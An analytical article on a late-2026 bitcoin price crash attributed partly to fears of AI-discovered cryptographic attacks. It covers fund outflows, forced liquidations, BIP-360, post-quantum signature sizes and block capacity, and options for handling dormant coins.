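| 2 December, late evening | about $59,300 | Torpey |
| 3 December, low | $50,926 | Inquisitr |
| 5 December, low | $40,907 | Inquisitr |
| 5 December, later | $42,887 | Inquisitr |

### What moved the price, and when

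Drake's warning of 7 October did no obvious lasting damage to bitcoin's price, which was higher in early November than the price Keel had received over the summer. Cabral (2026), in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*, dates the start of the decline to a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October. The breach may well have made holders nervous, but the price did not halve until after 4 November.

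Bitcoin's price had fallen 27% by the end of November. Investors reportedly withdrew $5.5 billion from US funds that hold bitcoin that month, the funds' worst month on record for withdrawals. About $1.64 billion of this left in the week of Aaronson's "bombshells" post, when Thanksgiving cut trading to four days. Withdrawals averaged roughly $410 million a day that week, compared with about $260 million a day earlier in November. They sped up as the rumour spread, but were already heavy before it reached a wide audience.

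The best-supported news hardly moved the price at first. Anthropic published its lattice attack late on 30 November and the US agencies issued their warning on 2 December, but late that evening bitcoin was only about $300 below its price two days earlier. It then fell by as much as 14% overnight, after eight technology companies backed the warning and Cloudflare's Matthew Prince posted about his briefing. When someone asked Prince whether RSA-2048 had been broken, he answered, "There are things worse than that," and later deleted the reply. Torpey reports that Prince was telling his followers "We're not doomed" by about 2 a.m. in New York.

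Some of that fall was probably a delayed reaction to the agencies' texts, which were hard to interpret. But the timing suggests that many traders sold because someone who knew more than they did was alarmed.

On Friday 4 December, the investor Martin Shkreli, citing unnamed sources, posted a new rumour that OpenAI had told US intelligence about a proof that P = BQP. BQP is the class of problems a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time, so if P = BQP, ordinary computers can solve them in polynomial time too. Those problems include recovering a Bitcoin private key, so the rumour was more relevant to Bitcoin than Musk's remark about RSA.

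Three quantum-computing companies, IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave, each lost more than 10% of their value after the post, perhaps because traders thought ordinary computers were about to match the companies' machines. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied within hours that the company had such a proof, but Bitcoin kept falling and reached its low early on Saturday.

### How much of the fall the fears explain

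The case that fears about cryptography drove the selling is strongest for 3 December. Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) notes that stocks were flat and gold rose that day. Higher interest rates or a general flight from risk would normally have hurt stocks too. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, told CNBC that fears about cryptographic security were driving the selling "in significant part".

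Analysts named other causes. Axel Rudolph of the trading platform IG said the fears had met "an already fragile risk appetite", and Fawad Razaqzada of StoneX pointed to growing expectations of interest-rate rises. The Korea Times adds that volatile technology stocks had already weakened bitcoin. These causes explain bitcoin's weakness in November better than a sudden drop on a night when little else had changed.

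Bitcoin fell by about $41,000 between 4 November and its low on 5 December, and about $22,000 of that fall came by the end of November. Even if cryptography caused all of December's fall, that accounts for a little less than half of the total. The rumours must also have caused some of November's fall, given how withdrawals sped up, but nobody has a good way of measuring how much.

Bitcoin also fell harder than most other large cryptocurrencies, according to Torpey. If traders had feared only that someone could solve elliptic-curve logarithms, Solana's coin should have fallen at least as far, because its addresses don't hide public keys. Borrowed money may explain the difference, or traders may have thought Bitcoin would take longer to replace its signatures. Geoff Kendrick of Standard Chartered made the second argument on 4 December, when the bank halved its forecast for bitcoin in 2027 to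 $100,000.

### Losing money without losing any coins

A price depends on what buyers expect, so it can fall because of something that may never happen. Suppose a bitcoin is worth $59,300 if its signatures hold and nothing if they fail. A buyer who comes to think failure is ten percentage points more likely will offer about $5,900 less. By this reasoning, the drop to $40,907 would mean that buyers had raised their estimate of the risk by 31 points. Nothing the governments or laboratories had said justified so large an increase, so other factors probably contributed to the drop.

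One of them was forced selling. A trader who puts up $10,000 and borrows $60,000 to buy bitcoin loses almost all of the $10,000 if the price falls 14%. Before that happens, the exchange sells the trader's bitcoin to recover the loan, which lowers the price further and brings other borrowers closer to a forced sale. Estimates of these forced sales around 3 December range from $1.4 billion (Halvorsen, 2026, *Bitcoin Slides 15% on Quantum Warnings, Then Recovers $2,000*) to $2.2 billion (Inquisitr).

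Bitcoin's total market value fell by far more than the value of the coins sold. A drop of $8,400 across about 20 million bitcoin comes to nearly $170 billion. That is most of the roughly $200 billion that the whole cryptocurrency market lost in 24 hours, as Sabin (2026) reported in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*.

Strategy, a company that exists largely to hold bitcoin, owned 852,500 BTC. With the price just under $51,000, the coins were worth nearly $20 billion less than Strategy had paid for them, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Dives Below $51,000 After NSA Encryption Warning* (2026). That implies an average cost of about $74,000 per coin, so its paper loss at Saturday's low was about $28 billion. Strategy still had every coin, so its loss would disappear if the price recovered, unlike the losses of traders whose exchanges had sold their positions.

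PYMNTS said in its headline that the threat could hit prices before it hit wallets. It reported that executives were racing to protect digital assets from AI-powered attacks and warned that investors might not wait for them. The Wall Street Journal reported that investors had feared for a week that Anthropic had found a flaw in a method used by Bitcoin or another large cryptocurrency. Bilanz published the article in German as *Durchbrüche in der KI-Kryptographie schüren die Angst vor einem Bitcoin-Weltuntergang* (2026).

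Other executives tried to calm the market. Brian Armstrong of Coinbase wrote that "a sense of urgency is healthy" but that there was no immediate threat. Cameron Winklevoss, co-founder of the exchange Gemini, pointed out that Bitcoin uses the curve secp256k1, not P-256, the one people were worried about. He was right, but this is only partly reassuring, because Valsorda had speculated about both P-256 and Curve25519, which have quite different designs. An attack that worked on both would probably exploit something that most curves of their size share, and secp256k1 is the same size.

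In September the investor Liron Shapira predicted that AI could cause a 50% crash in bitcoin within two years by undermining its security, according to OECD's *Debate Over AI-Driven Threats to Bitcoin's Security and Value* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor. Vitalik Buterin disagreed because he thought crypto networks could adapt. By 6 December bitcoin had lost more than 40% since early September, close to the fall Shapira predicted. He had expected attacks on Bitcoin's cryptography to cause the crash, but the price fell this far on fear of an attack alone. Buterin's argument depends on how quickly a network can adapt, which for Bitcoin means replacing its signatures.

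### What BIP-360 would change

Changes to Bitcoin's rules usually begin as a numbered Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, or BIP. BIP-360 would add a type of output that works much like Taproot. A Taproot output records a public key and can commit to a set of alternative spending conditions. The new type would drop the key and record only a hash of the conditions, so no public key would be exposed until the owner spent the coins.

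As of 2026, the BIP-360 draft did not add a post-quantum signature. Other proposals would have to create spending conditions that check ML-DSA or SLH-DSA signatures. Without them, the new output would give a Taproot user roughly the protection that older hashed addresses already offer. BIP-360 matters mainly because it would provide a place for the new signatures. In late October, Stone described it as an inactive draft.

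### What bigger signatures would do to block space

Every candidate to replace Bitcoin's signatures takes up more space. A Schnorr signature takes 64 bytes. The smallest version of ML-DSA in NIST's standard has a signature of 2,420 bytes and a public key of 1,312 bytes. SLH-DSA has a public key of only 32 bytes, but the smallest signature in its standard takes 7,856 bytes.

Bitcoin limits each block to 4 million units of "weight". A byte of signature data counts as one unit, and most other bytes count as four. A Taproot payment with one input and two outputs has 137 ordinary bytes (548 units) and 68 units of signature data, for a total of 616 units. About 6,500 such payments fit in a block.

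With ML-DSA, the payment would have to include the public key as well as the signature, because the output held only a hash. That makes 548 + 2,420 + 1,312 = 4,280 units, plus a few bytes of packaging, and a block would hold about 930 payments. The same sum for the other schemes gives:

| Scheme | Relies on | Signature | Public key | Payments per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnorr (now in use) | elliptic curve | 64 bytes | 32 bytes | about 6,500 |
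| FN-DSA-512 | structured lattices | 666 bytes | 897 bytes | about 1,900 |
| ML-DSA-44 | structured lattices | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | about 930 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | hash functions | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | about 470 |

At one block every ten minutes, Bitcoin could handle about 11 simple payments a second with Schnorr signatures, 1.5 with ML-DSA and fewer than one with SLH-DSA. Developers could reduce this loss of capacity by giving the new signatures a lower weight or allowing bigger blocks. But bigger blocks need more storage and bandwidth, and Bitcoin's users spent years in the 2010s fighting over block size.

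SLH-DSA signatures are large because the scheme makes cautious assumptions. It remains secure as long as its hash function does, and Bitcoin already depends on hash functions. Lattice signatures are smaller, but they rely on the structure that Anthropic's new algorithm exploits. CIRG found the attack useless against the standard versions. HAWK offered even shorter signatures, but the cryptocurrency exchange LCX noted that the larger keys it needed after the July attack made it far less attractive.

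In a hybrid that requires both an ML-DSA signature and a Schnorr one, the extra signature and key would add about 96 units, or roughly 2%, to a payment of nearly 4,300.

SLH-DSA would also be awkward for hardware wallet makers such as Ledger. Producing one compact SLH-DSA signature takes about two million hash computations. An ordinary computer does that quickly, but the small chip in a hardware wallet could take many seconds.

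Hash-based signatures can be shorter if each key signs only once. A common design with 256-bit hashes takes about 2,100 bytes. One-time keys would fit the old advice to use a fresh address for every payment, but people sometimes sign a second version of a payment to offer a higher fee. Signing twice with a one-time key could reveal enough for a thief to forge another signature.

### Why agreement is slow

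Nobody can order the network to upgrade. Developers have to agree on a design, the people who run Bitcoin's software have to install it, and miners have to enforce it. Wallets and exchanges then have to support it before most owners can use it. Inquisitr reports that the last upgrade, Taproot, took three years and came into force in 2021.

On that schedule, a proposal published in January 2027 would take effect in January 2030, and owners would begin moving their coins only then. Cloudflare, which can make such a decision on its own, announced on 3 December that it was moving its full migration up from 2029 to 2027.

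Moving the coins would also take time. If owners had 100 million separate amounts to move, each in its own payment, the transfers would take 107 days at 6,500 payments a block, even if nobody used Bitcoin for anything else. Owners could save space by combining several amounts in one payment, but this would show that the amounts belonged to the same person.

After the warnings, nine developers of Bitcoin Core, the software that most of the network's computers run, pledged to produce post-quantum proposals by January 2027, according to Halvorsen. BIP-360 was already a draft proposal, but the pledge may matter more because the people best placed to write the code had given themselves a deadline of weeks.

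The developers also need to persuade people who have already heard several alarms. Sabin compares the encryption scare with October's panic over flaws in the programming language PHP, which proved much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. She worries that fewer people will believe the next warning even if it is accurate. Bitcoin, unlike a company that can migrate because one well-informed executive is worried, needs thousands of strangers to be worried at about the same time.

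Attackers may also make slower progress for a while. According to a report by The Information that Torpey cites, OpenAI's Mark Chen told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break cryptography, including the discrete logarithm problem. That lowers the chance of another sudden discovery at OpenAI, but it also means OpenAI will not gather evidence of how well secp256k1 resists its best models.

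### Coins whose owners never move them

An upgrade protects only the coins that their owners move, and the private keys to many of the 1.7 million BTC in the oldest outputs may be lost. If the old signatures stay valid, whoever first learns to calculate private keys can take these coins and sell them.

The alternative is to stop accepting the old signatures after some date. Michael Saylor, co-founder of Strategy, expects Bitcoin to phase out vulnerable signatures and says the change will "reinforce its scarcity". Freezing 1.7 million BTC would indeed remove about 8% of the supply, which would benefit Strategy as the owner of 852,500 other coins. But some of the frozen coins would belong to living people who missed the deadline because they were in prison, ill or unaware of it. Many of Bitcoin's supporters value it because no majority can take their money, and they would see a freeze as a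 terrible precedent.

A compromise would limit how fast old coins can move. If about 34,000 keys hold the oldest outputs, with 50 BTC each, and the rules let one output move per block, a thief would need about eight months to take them all. At $43,000 a coin, about $310 million worth could reach the market each day. Investors pulled more than that out of US bitcoin funds on a single Friday in November, so the market could probably absorb it, though not easily.

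Some owners could also reclaim frozen coins later. Most modern wallets calculate their private keys from a recovery phrase by repeated hashing. A thief who worked out one private key from its public key still could not work backwards to the phrase. The network could therefore require a zero-knowledge proof that the claimant knows the phrase, which the thief could not produce. Nakamoto's coins are older than recovery phrases, so they could not be reclaimed this way.

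Solana could use a similar method. Its signature scheme, EdDSA, hashes a secret seed to produce the number used for signing, and an attacker who recovered that number would not learn the seed. Mumtaz's customers would therefore still have a secret if the curve were broken, but Solana would need new rules before that secret could protect anything.

### Whether hashing and signatures form two layers

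Joe Burnett of Strive offered a more hopeful view on 29 November. He argued that most bitcoin has two independent protections: an address that hides the public key behind a hash, and a signature that proves the right to spend. They depend on different mathematics, so one could fail while the other held. EconoTimes reports that he thought this would give holders time to move to a safer address format and developers time to upgrade the network before the second protection failed.

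"Most" is accurate, but Glassnode counted 35.4% of the supply as missing a layer in November, which is enough to give a thief plenty of targets. Only the signature protects those coins. If somebody could calculate private keys from public ones, Burnett's window would already have closed for them, including any held by exchanges that reuse their addresses.

Some owners of old coins seem to have drawn that conclusion. Torpey reports that on 3 December, four wallets that had been inactive since about 2010 each moved 50 BTC to addresses that keep the public key hidden. A single payment from each wallet gave its coins an extra layer of protection.

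Even coins with both layers lose the hash's protection while a payment waits to be included in a block. If an attack took only minutes, coins could be stolen while their owner was moving them to safety.

A panic would make the wait much longer. If a million people tried to move their coins at once, at 6,500 payments a block, the last of them would wait about 26 hours with their public keys visible. An attack that took a day would not harm careful users in a normal week, but during a panic it could succeed against the people at the back of the queue, who would tend to be those who had offered the lowest fees.

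Burnett's window is also only useful if holders can move their coins to a signature that the attack can't forge, and in December 2026 Bitcoin still had none. So his argument works if the attack is slow and becomes known early, and the upgrade is finished before anyone speeds the attack up. Taproot took three years, which suggests that finishing in time would be difficult.

Developers could make the hash protect coins during spending too. An owner would first record on the blockchain a hash of the public key and the planned payment, then reveal the payment some hours later. A thief who learned the key at that point would be too late to record a matching hash, so the network would reject the theft. This too requires a change to Bitcoin's rules, and somebody would have to use coins that were already safe to pay the fee for recording the hash.
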